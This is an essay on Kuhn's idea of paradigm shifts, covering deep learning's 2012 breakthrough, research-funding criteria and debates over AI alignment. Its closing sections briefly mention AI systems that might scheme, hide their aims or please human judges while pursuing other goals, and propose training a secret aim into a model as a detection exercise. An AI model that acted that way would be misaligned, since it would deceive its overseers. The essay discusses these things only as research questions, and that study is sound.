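In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered an annual contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Each program learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories and then had five guesses at the category of each new picture. The Toronto network missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, while the next best entry missed it 26.2 percent of the time. The winning error rate had fallen by only about two points the year before.

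The network had about 60 million adjustable connections, and two graphics cards trained it with back-propagation in about a week. Its main ideas were more than twenty years old, and the new elements were mostly data and computing power.

This result persuaded people whom earlier results had not, partly because of how the contest worked. The organisers set the problem and withheld the answers, and the Toronto team had to beat rivals who had been working hard on the same problem. Researchers still argued over whether the network would help with the harder task of locating several objects in one picture. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, tested this with Ross Girshick and other colleagues. In 2013 they reported that such a network had raised the best score on a standard test by more than 30 percent. By 2014 nearly all the leading entries in the ImageNet contest were deep,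 or many-layered, networks.

The rivals in computer vision changed their minds within about two years because they could see that the new method solved their own problem better. They did not need Kuhn's theory to persuade them, though his account of how paradigms win fits this episode well.

The contest did not answer Schneider's question, which was about psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionists hoped to replace formal rules and sentence-like representations in theories of the mind with patterns of activity spread over many units. A program that labels photographs well may work differently from a person who looks at them. It is still an open question how far the connectionists' ideas, which were right for building machines, also explain the human mind.

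### Revolutions that did not arrive

Other groups made announcements similar to the connectionists', so it is not obvious that people should have listened to the connectionists in 1987. Leahey's *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992) describes a case from 1971, when the psychologist David Palermo drew on Kuhn to argue that behaviourism was ripe for a revolution. Behaviourists explained what people do as responses to stimuli, and Palermo listed experimental results as anomalies they could not explain. He expected Noam Chomsky's linguistics to supply psychology's next paradigm.

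Psychology did change, but most experimental psychologists took their new ideas from the computer and treated the mind as a processor of information. Leahey doubts that this was a revolution either. He found no sign in the behaviourists' papers that the supposed anomalies had caused a crisis, because the behaviourists had extended their theory to cover them. Palermo named the wrong successor even though he had Kuhn's vocabulary, a list of anomalies and a famous challenger.

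Leahey's article also helps explain why such claims are hard to judge. The historian I. B. Cohen proposed that an event counts as a scientific revolution only if people at the time described it as one. But after 1962 people could take that description from Kuhn's book. One participant recalled that everybody at his research centre at the University of Minnesota "toted around their little copy". Leahey thinks the book worked as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because young psychologists enjoyed seeing themselves as revolutionaries. Their testimony is therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been before 1962. The same applies to anyone who has read Kuhn, including AI alignment researchers who describe their field as preparadigmatic.

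AI had its own disappointments. In the early 1990s some researchers hoped to understand life and intelligence through artificial life, the study of simulated organisms. In one system, programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for a computer's time and memory. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark ranked artificial life beside symbolic AI and connectionism as one of the three main approaches to AI, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM, but few people would list it there today.

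In 1987 the connectionists had a better case than Palermo because their method answered a known objection. An outsider could reasonably have thought them more likely to succeed and funded their research. But the outsider could not have predicted from the talk of paradigms that they would succeed and artificial life would not.

### The dispute over "foundation models"

In August 2021 researchers at Stanford University published a report of more than 200 pages on what they called "foundation models". These were models like GPT-3, a large neural network that OpenAI trained on text from the internet, and the researchers had founded a centre to study them. Engineers used to build a separate system for each task, but they had already begun to adapt one such model to many. Percy Liang, the centre's director, said in remarks published by the company Snorkel AI that the term "language model" undersold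 what the systems could do. To his group, the change "signified a paradigm shift in how AI systems were built".

Many researchers disliked the name "foundation models". Malik, who had helped to confirm the 2012 result, told the centre's own workshop that these models were "castles in the air". Marcus and Davis (2021) reported his remark, along with other scientists' doubts, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* In his *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), Malik explained that he found the models quite useful but thought that intelligence must rest on perceiving and acting in a physical world. He wrote that language models had so far shown their power only in "narrow" settings.

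Malik's last point looks weaker now that these models write software and prove theorems. But the critics were right that "foundation" suggests something solid, and the Stanford researchers had themselves found weaknesses. According to Tech Monitor, they reported that many of the models learned from text gathered indiscriminately from the internet, and that companies kept most of them private. Liang admitted that the idea of a model as the bedrock of AI was "aspirational". The report used "foundation" to mean an unfinished base on which others build, and avoided "foundational" because it might suggest that the models supplied basic principles. In *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and Liang welcomed the debate as necessary for setting good norms.

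Liang's claim of a paradigm shift was fairly safe because it described something engineers were already doing. GPT-3 was a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, since other engineers modelled their work on it. The name "foundation models" was riskier because it also suggested the models were reliable, which nobody had shown.

### Calls to replace language models

Some leaders of the last revolution are now announcing another. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models" instead, which would learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

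LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Chinese summary of a Korean newspaper's report, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Language models predict the next word, which he thinks works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict. He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. Others have made the same move. Louis Castricato had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

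LeCun has been right before when most experts were wrong, which is a reason to take him seriously. But like Rosenblatt, he is making this claim before there are results to support it. His critics can also point out that language models have kept improving at tasks that sceptics thought beyond them. The gap he describes is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that his approach will solve it.

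Kuhn's two conditions for a successful new paradigm suggest what evidence would show that world models are one. The first is that a new paradigm solves a problem that nothing else can. World models would meet this condition if, for example, a robot that used one learned unfamiliar household jobs from a few hours' practice and clearly beat the best robots that run on language models, with a similar amount of data and computing power. As with ImageNet, people outside the company that built the robot should choose the jobs, and rival laboratories should be able to reproduce the result. The second condition is that a new paradigm keeps the old one's strengths, so the new systems would have to match language models at programming and mathematics, or work alongside them.

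A change in what rivals do would be better evidence than speeches. LeCun would have a strong case if the companies that sell language models began to rebuild their main products around world models, as vision researchers rebuilt their systems around deep networks. His case would be weak if language models learned to run robots just as well.

In January 2025 he at least gave dates, saying that the current paradigm probably had three to five years left and that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. This forecast can turn out to be wrong, unlike the claim that Darwinism is in crisis, which has no deadline. But engineers may well combine the two approaches, and then people will argue over which component is central.

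## Can a revolution be ordered in advance? Business language and research funding

Percy Liang meant it as praise when he said that foundation models signified a paradigm shift, and hardly anyone now uses the phrase in any other way. Executives, politicians and advertisers announce paradigm shifts before they happen. Since the 2000s the main public research funders in the United States and Europe have asked for them too, inviting scientists to propose work that might overturn a field or open a new one, although it is far from clear that a committee can recognise such work in a proposal.

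### How "paradigm shift" became a compliment

By 1974 "paradigm" was fashionable enough to mock. Horgan describes a *New Yorker* cartoon from that year in which a young woman gushes to a smug-looking man that he is the first person to use the word to her "in real life".

Joel Barker, an American futurist, took the idea of paradigm shifts to business audiences in the 1980s through talks, films and a book later reissued as *Paradigms*. He defined a paradigm as a set of rules that set boundaries and explain how to succeed within them. His favourite example was the quartz watch. Swiss researchers built a prototype in 1967, but Barker said Swiss manufacturers saw no future in a watch without a mainspring, and Japanese firms took much of their market. He concluded that everyone goes back to zero when a paradigm shifts. Don Tapscott and Art Caston's *Paradigm Shift* (1993) told managers that networks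 of small computers were replacing central mainframes and that companies had to reorganise around them.

Barker kept Kuhn's point that success with old methods can blind people to new ones. But customers settled the dispute over watches through what they bought, and nobody had to give up a belief about nature. Kuhn's scientists also don't go back to zero, because they expect a new paradigm to keep most of the old one's ability to solve problems.

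The phrase reached the White House in 1990, when James Pinkerton, a young aide to President George H. W. Bush, announced a "New Paradigm" to the World Future Society, according to the Washington Examiner's *Block That Paradigm!* (1995). Time's *Old Paradigm, New Paradigm* reported that Pinkerton explained the idea through Ptolemy and Copernicus, comparing big government to the old model of the universe. In a speech reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Bush set out its principles, which included helping poor tenants to run or buy their public housing. Bush's own budget director, Richard Darman, responded with "Brother, can you paradigm?" The Economic Policy Institute (1991) objected that the plan offered new public programmes without visible funding. Unlike Copernicus, who had a worked-out system that astronomers could compare with Ptolemy's, Pinkerton had a list of policies.

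Kuhn disliked the popular use of his term. He meant a change that specialists recognise, usually afterwards, and that requires them to give something up. Chemists who followed Lavoisier, for example, lost their explanation of why metals are alike. Whether a change looks like a revolution also depends on a person's work. Kuhn's example was the discovery of X-rays in 1895. Astronomers could accept them as one more kind of radiation, but physicists who used cathode ray tubes had to consider that X-rays might have affected their earlier experiments unnoticed.

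Companies that market a product as a paradigm shift do so before any specialist has judged it, and they seldom mention what buyers will lose. They may be right about the change without being in a position to certify it. A blog essay on Kuhn's book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions (Modern Library Nonfiction #69)*, calls the marketing of AI a "paradigm grift", though it accepts that AI reflects a new era in computing.

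### The request for transformative research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of America's basic research. In *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007), the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, asked the agency to set up a separate programme for ideas that challenge the prevailing view. The board defined transformative research as work based on ideas that could "radically change our understanding" of a major concept, or that leads to "the creation of a new paradigm or field".

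The board thought that experts with a stake in the current paradigm often dismiss radical proposals, and that many scientists therefore never submit them. It pointed to NSF's small exploratory awards, which bypass the normal review. Each part of the agency could spend up to 5 percent of its programme money on them, but the awards received only about 0.5 percent in 2004. Under the new programme, which the board hoped would "seed new scientific revolutions", applicants would be the first to judge whether their own idea was transformational.

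Most researchers the board interviewed thought NSF was hostile to challenges, but NSF replied that most applicants in a recent survey thought it already welcomed transformative work. Both could be true, because a survey of applicants misses people who were too discouraged to apply.

Kuhn's work partly supports the board. He wrote that the "evaluative procedures characteristic of normal science" cannot by themselves settle a choice between paradigms, because they depend partly on the paradigm in dispute. Peer review is one of those procedures. But if reviewers cannot judge a rival paradigm fairly, it is hard to see how they could identify a future one from a dozen-page proposal. The board conceded that telling innovative from transformative research was "difficult at best" and perhaps possible only in hindsight.

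Its main example shows the difficulty. In the early 1950s Charles Townes was trying to build the maser, the forerunner of the laser, at Columbia University. After two years without success, the current and former chairmen of his department, both Nobel laureates, told him to stop wasting money. He refused, and about two months later the device worked. The chairmen were wrong, but Townes did not overthrow a paradigm. He relied on accepted quantum physics, and his colleagues doubted only that the machine would work. Tenure protected him, and a prize for promising a revolution might not have helped.

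According to *Good Transformations* (2012), NSF added the words "potentially transformative" to its intellectual merit criterion, effective January 2008. The board had wanted to leave ordinary review alone, so in this respect NSF went further than the board had asked. The National Academies' *Fostering Transformative Research in the Geographical Sciences* (2019) suggests that the new emphasis may have been a response to shrinking budgets and foreign competition.

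### The rules in 2026

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the European Research Council (ERC) adopted similar language but have since toned it down.

| Funder | Earlier question to reviewers | Question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Does the work explore "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts"? | The same |
| NIH | Does the project "challenge and seek to shift current research or clinical practice paradigms"? | Do new concepts or methods add to the importance of the work? |
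| ERC | How far is the research "high risk/high gain"? | Are the aims ambitious, and is the approach scientifically convincing? |

The University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities* still gives applicants the question about transformative research. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) explains that the agency postponed the new proposal guide it had planned for 2026, so the old guide remains in force with supplements. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November the agency also dropped a plan to align its grantmaking with a proposal from the White House budget office.

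NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* applies to most research grants with due dates from 25 January 2025. It no longer mentions paradigms, and it reminds reviewers that a project without novel concepts may still be critically important to its field.

The ERC (2026) still describes its mission as funding "ground-breaking, high-risk, and ambitious" research, but its questions to reviewers do not mention risk. A panel first reads a five-page account of the idea and considers the detailed methods only if the proposal passes this stage. The council also offers about 30 larger grants a year, of up to €7 million each, to people who might, for example, have "a vision to transform their field". Reviewers ask whether the applicant is an "undisputed leader" among researchers at the same career stage. They probably find excellent scientists this way, but Kuhn thought that new paradigms often came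 from people who were young or new to their field, and such people may not yet have an undisputed reputation.

The American government wants to go further. *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report by the White House science adviser, argues that panels which decide by consensus discourage transformative ideas. It recommends longer grants, controlled experiments on how agencies choose what to fund, and "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the others dislike. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promised to try golden tickets, awards of five years or more and new measures of novelty. Neal Lane, who directed NSF in the 1990s, criticised the White House report for dismissing peer review, according to Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report*.

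### Do reviewers penalise new ideas?

The best experiment on this, published in 2016 by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl, used a real grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who did not know the applicants' names. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined medical subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result fits the board's complaint about invested experts. But the scores alone do not show that the reviewers were wrong, since there may be good reasons why no one had combined those topics before, and specialists may notice more flaws.

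Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt (2025), whom Stone cites, examined more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. They used four measures of risk, including whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work, and found that NIH renewed risky grants markedly less often than safer ones. They controlled for differences between the scientists and their institutions, but they could not assign risk at random.

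Discussion among reviewers may add to the caution. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran two grant competitions in which 369 reviewers scored proposals, saw scores they believed came from other reviewers, and could then change their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs.

Journals seem to treat novelty better than funders do. In 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, measuring novelty by how unusual the mixture of journals in each reference list was. The acceptance rate for the most novel fifth was 6.5 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that were conventional in most of their references did better still. Journal reviewers see finished results, however, whereas funders' reviewers have to guess whether there will be any. Reviewers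 may therefore object less to new ideas than to the uncertainty that comes with them. That objection is more reasonable, though a funder of exploratory work has to tolerate the uncertainty.

### Do their scores predict anything?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers, even among scientists with similar records. Reviewers can therefore distinguish stronger proposals from weaker ones to some extent.

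Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016, looking only at the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20 percent. They found that scores within this group were poor at distinguishing productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible because reviewers can reject poor work, but when money is short a funder is mostly choosing among good proposals, and the ranking does little to predict which of those will be productive.

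Counts of papers and citations are a doubtful measure of revolutions. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 and identified those that cited combinations of journals never cited together before. The most novel articles were more likely than others to end up in the top 1 percent by citations, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. A funder who checks results after three years would probably undervalue them.

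### What happens when funders ask for revolutions

Applicants can learn to promise whatever funders request. Christiaan Vinkers and colleagues counted positive words such as "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented" in the abstracts of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. About 2 percent of abstracts contained at least one such word in the late 1970s, compared with 17.5 percent in 2014. The share of revolutionary work surely did not rise that much. Funding criteria can't be the only cause, since these were papers rather than proposals and journals also reward excitement.

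In 2024 Hao Peng and colleagues analysed thousands of funded and rejected applications to NIH, NSF and a Danish foundation. Those with the most promotional language were up to twice as likely to be funded. But promotional language was also associated with more innovative proposals and more citations later, so it carried some information. It does so only while some applicants hold back. If a form requires everyone to claim a transformation, modest applicants have to exaggerate or lose, and reviewers learn less from the claim.

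The question is also awkward for honest applicants. Someone who wants to measure a known quantity ten times more accurately might find the anomaly that starts a crisis, but she cannot say so in advance. Kuhn made a similar point in 1959 at a conference in Utah on how to identify creative scientists. Many attendees were interested in people who think freely and reject old solutions, but Kuhn answered that scientists mostly break with a tradition after working deep inside it, because only someone who knows exactly what to expect can tell that something has gone wrong.

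### What a funder can select for

A committee can judge whether a question matters, whether the applicant can do the work, and whether the plan would produce an informative result even if the hoped-for idea is false. It can also see when its members disagree, and golden tickets make use of this by letting a single reviewer fund a proposal. Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 (best) to 9. A safe proposal gets 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.7, and a divisive one gets 1, 1 and 8, an average of 3.3. The safe proposal has the better average, but either reviewer who gave the divisive one a 1 could use a golden ticket to fund it. A bad proposal with one misguided admirer might get 1, 8 and 8 and be funded the same way, so a funder should ration the tickets and record how the chosen projects turn out.

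A funder can also give scientists time, as Columbia gave Townes. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied 73 biologists and medical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The three compared these scientists with similar ones on ordinary NIH grants and estimated that the institute's support nearly doubled their output of papers in the top 1 percent by citations. It also increased the number of papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. This looks like what a funder of risky work should want, but the institute chose its scientists for their promise and gave them generous budgets, so the longer terms may not explain the whole difference.

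When reviewers cannot rank good proposals reliably, a funder could draw lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for transformative ideas. A panel checks that each proposal is potentially transformative and workable, and a random draw decides among those that pass. In a survey that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63 percent of the applicants who responded accepted this method and 25 percent opposed it. This is evidence that scientists will tolerate a lottery, but it does not show whether a lottery finds better science. A lottery does spare reviewers from making distinctions they cannot make reliably, but applicants still have to call their ideas transformative to enter the draw.

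Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, concludes that nobody can yet properly judge most proposed reforms, because funders have run so few experiments and have no accepted measure of good research. This is right about the reforms now on offer, but NSF could take proposals that divide its reviewers, fund a random half of them, and compare both groups of applicants ten or fifteen years later. The comparison would show whether the proposals that panels now reject for being too divisive are worth the money, though it would not identify revolutions in advance.

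## Does calling AI alignment "preparadigmatic" excuse vagueness?

Funders ask scientists to promise new paradigms, but many researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, say their field does not yet have its first. Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025) traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago and warned that a self-improving AI could threaten human survival. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. Now students compete for places, and applications to one of the main training programmes have risen about twentyfold in three years. Some alignment researchers train and test existing models, while others work on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of idealised agents.

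### Who uses the label

The agent foundations group Dovetail explains in a short note, *Pre-paradigmatic*, that the label means researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail adds that researchers do largely agree on which problems need a paradigm, so much of its own work consists of finding definitions.

Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, made the same point by comparing alignment with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A complexity theorist can usually place a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because students learn early how each kind of result fits into the field, whether it's a faster method for some problem or a proof that no method can beat a certain speed. A reader of the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, has to guess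 a post's school from the author's name. Shimi concluded that alignment, unlike complexity theory, doesn't have a paradigm.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, based practical advice on the label "preparadigmatic" in *How to get into independent research on alignment agency* (2021). He wrote that alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, involving technology that nobody had invented. Newcomers therefore had to find new "frames", or ways of posing the problem, and spend a lot of effort explaining them. Wentworth thought this discussion would eventually produce a paradigm. Explaining their frames was also how newcomers got grants, because grantmakers had no shared standard for judging the work.

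### The charge

Suppose a researcher proposes a theory of what it means for an AI system to have a goal, and a colleague asks what would show that the theory is wrong. The researcher could reply that the field is preparadigmatic, which may explain why nobody has agreed on a test. But a researcher who stops there is making the youth argument, and the theory could last for years because nobody has said what it should achieve.

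On LessWrong, the forum from which the Alignment Forum grew, a newcomer with a background in AI research asked whether alignment was a science at all. To this reader, the writers seemed to be inventing a fictional world, leaving basic terms undefined, making unrealistic assumptions about AI systems, and using loose mathematics to reach conclusions they already favoured. Two of the replies called the field preparadigmatic, and one of them pointed out that historians and mathematicians also work without experiments. That comparison answers the question about experiments but not the complaint about undefined terms, since mathematicians define theirs.

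Another forum user complained that machine learning researchers have established standards of rigour and the forums do not, so personality and fashion have too much influence on which work people admire. Someone else added that this rewards coining terms and using mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a useful claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They instead examined a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and found "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables. They are not neutral, since AI safety advocates had accused them of doing dangerous work. Their criticism also concerns the case for expecting catastrophe, and a field could be vague about the size of a danger but precise about a method for reducing it.

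Ford's criticism is about institutions. Alignment researchers often skip journals and conferences because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Ford that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. The researchers also depend on a small circle of donors and live in the same few cities, and many are close friends. Ford thinks their ideas therefore get too little scrutiny, and cites a paper warning that studies of "scheming" by AI systems may repeat the mistakes of ape language research, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The scheming studies are experiments on real models, so conceptual work is not the only kind at risk. Peer review would be only a partial remedy, because some overworked reviewers in computer science now hand the job to ChatGPT. Transformer gets most of its money from one of the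 largest funders of AI safety research, so this criticism doesn't come from a hostile outsider.

A participant in a public LessWrong dialogue remarked that most people who call alignment preparadigmatic don't seem to have read Kuhn. If so, that would help explain how the word could become an excuse for vagueness, since they may not know that Kuhn recommended constant criticism for fields without a paradigm.

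### Thomas Kwa's reading of Kuhn

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people who call alignment "preparadigmatic" often draw the wrong lesson from the label. Kuhn wrote that paradigms win their status by solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. Kwa argues that in a field with several schools, those practitioners include members of rival schools, so an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that they already consider important. Solving them shows that at least part of the approach's picture is right. The schools will not arrive at a paradigm by explaining their frames to one another until everyone settles on an average.

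Kwa's advice is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's. He thinks researchers should talk to other schools mainly to learn which problems those schools care about, then work on one of those problems using the researchers' own methods. His examples of people from different schools were Soares; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic; and David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks. Kwa conceded that people must first develop their frames far enough to solve something.

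The image contest of 2012 fits this account. Hinton's students beat vision researchers at labelling photographs, so they did not need to persuade them to share their view of the mind. Kwa also reads Kuhn accurately on how paradigms win, but the disagreement with Wentworth is partly one of emphasis. Wentworth told newcomers to say what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them, to give plenty of examples, and, if they were theorists, to sketch possible experiments. One reader of Wentworth's post replied, much as Kwa might, that people could stay too long at the level of research agendas, and that good researchers in other fields avoided alignment because they found it hard to measure progress in it.

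Kwa's advice works only if the schools share a problem. Dovetail thinks they do, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) are less sure. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, they compare three concepts of alignment and argue that a realistic step could advance one and set back another, because researchers fear different dangers and hold different values. For example, if a company trained a model to follow instructions more reliably, someone who mainly fears that AI systems will ignore people would call this progress. Someone more worried that a few people will use AI to seize power might not, because the model would obey those people too.

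But the schools need to share only one problem, and most would probably welcome a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims. One team could train a secret aim into a model and challenge the others to find it, each with its own methods. An approach that kept succeeding would impress people who rejected its framework.

Kwa also considers the preparadigmatic framing overrated, and would prefer that researchers study big engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. He objects that Kuhn's stages have little clear support beyond the cases in Kuhn's own book, though he says he could change his mind if a study defined the terms measurably and tested them on data since the 1960s. The doubts about Kuhn's account of the chemical revolution support this objection, but they also weaken Kwa's first argument, because it shows only what people who accept Kuhn ought to do.

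A further objection is that Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, in which people can disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to produce something, an advanced AI that is good for humanity, and Kwa thinks they agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it. Jha and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they agree. The comparison with Apollo is also awkward, because its engineers could rely on Newton's mechanics, and Wentworth complains that alignment has nothing like it. Kwa expects it never will. He thinks theories of artificial agents will look more like biology than physics, so researchers will understand the general picture fairly early and spend most of their time on the mechanisms.

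His last reason has grown stronger. He says that until recently researchers had no artificial agents to study, so they could not develop theories with testable predictions. Wentworth could fairly say in 2021 that nobody had invented the technology. Researchers now have capable systems to experiment on, so anyone who still offers no test needs a better explanation than that the field is young.

### Has any result won over rival schools?

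By Kwa's standard, the best candidate is probably training from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second program to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the system. OpenAI then applied the method to language models and other companies followed, so the method is a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense. But the problem it solved was getting a system to behave in ways people approve of. Some researchers fear that a capable system will learn to please its judges while pursuing other aims, and they think that problem is unsolved.

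*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, is fairly optimistic about work on existing models. It argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But it says this improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. The essay presents these claims as its author's intuitions and illustrates them with fake graphs. Even a higher score would persuade only people who trust the measure. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish the ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" they use in experiments.

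Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network computes its outputs, has at least one result that outsiders came to accept. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, recalls that some deep learning researchers once doubted that anyone would find interesting structure inside these networks, but early papers found it. Sharkey argues that the field was never preparadigmatic because it inherited a paradigm from neuroscience and connectionism. Its researchers assume that a network represents things by patterns of activity across many units, and they switch off parts of the network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

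However, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also describes a crisis. The field has no satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic thing its researchers look for, and one feature often splits into several when they search in more detail. If Sharkey is right, a field can have a paradigm and still be vague about its central concept. He concedes that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it preparadigmatic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) divides the field into three "complementary paradigms": explaining trained models, studying how mechanisms develop during training, and designing models that are easier to understand. These are paradigms only in a broad sense, so counting them doesn't tell us much. More usefully, the review reports calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

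Work without a paradigm can also be precise. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory of logical induction, which describes how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. They treated the probabilities as betting prices and required that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently could win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. They proved that an algorithm meets this criterion, though it is far too slow to use. Mathematicians can check the proof, but it doesn't settle whether the result helps to align real systems, which is the question that matters by Kwa's standard.

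### What defenders of the label say

One defence is that the word admits weakness. A LessWrong user guessed that the field would eventually throw away more than 80 percent of its output, and concluded that outsiders should give a preparadigmatic field little credit. This is a fair reading of Kuhn, and someone who uses the word this way isn't asking to be excused for vagueness. But a field that admits weakness can still get funding. In the comments on his post, Wentworth said that he and Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications, would probably rank projects very differently but agree on which ones deserved money at all. Funds were plentiful, so a plausible account of how the project could help was enough. That is a sensible way to spread money among rival schools, but it sets a low standard for each project.

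A stronger defence is that early fields need conceptual work before their experiments can tell them much. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives the example of a microprocessor. Engineers understand it completely, but disabling its parts one at a time, as interpretability researchers do with networks, fails to reveal how it works. The same essay imagines people without the concept of entropy studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. They might decide that it measures several unrelated things. Wentworth's *The Plan* compares alignment to building an extremely tall tower. The builders would learn more from testing metals, beams and columns than from building slightly taller towers, at least until they were close to the goal.

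These examples show that an experiment can mislead people who lack the right concept, but not that postponing experiments helps them find it. Wentworth's builders test their beams constantly. According to Kuhn, the Leyden jar came from electricians who thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, so a rough idea was useful because it gave them something to try. Wentworth also accepted that builders with only 18 to 24 months should use whatever understanding they have. That case matters more the faster AI improves.

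Shimi worried that the field might settle on the wrong standards. A paradigm built around a single idea, such as agency, might take decades to produce anything useful. If researchers instead fixed one definition of "AI" and one of "well-behaved", they could all make steady progress on the wrong problem. He therefore wanted several paradigms to coexist, but still asked anyone proposing a solution to state which AI systems it was for and what good behaviour it assumed.

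### Which standards should a young field keep?

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for both conceptual and experimental work. They include publishing plans and data, matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, and inviting others to break a result. The duties grow with the importance of the claim. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers must show that it will not do certain things, even in situations nobody has tested. A system that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time may still be unacceptable if one of the remaining cases is a catastrophe.

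| Kind of claim | Minimum duties |
|---|---|
| Early conceptual work | Label conjectures, keep a list of what is uncertain, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experiments used to steer research | Publish an analysis plan, report failures, provide what others need to repeat the work |
| Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | Independent replication or a hostile test, a report on attempts to break the method, an audit of uncertainties |
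| Claims used to justify releasing a system | All eight principles |

The first row is a good reply to the argument that the field is young. Under it, theorists don't have to run experiments, but they do have to say which of their statements are guesses. It may still be too lenient, because the newcomer on LessWrong could have found a post that met all three duties and left its main terms undefined. Theorists should also have to name a problem that their idea is meant to help solve, which both Wentworth and Kwa would want.

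Navaie presents the code as a way to make Kuhn's five values checkable, and adds a sixth, worst-case safety margin. Judging work by such general values should worry Shimi less than a single definition of the problem would. But Kuhn thought it healthy for scientists to apply the same values differently, and a scoring system would leave less room for those differences.

The evidence for the code is thin so far. In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or outside test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also led an audit that scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83 percent of the scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored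 near zero in every group of papers, but its published averages for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1. Only full reporting and keeping a structured account of uncertainty scored zero in every group.

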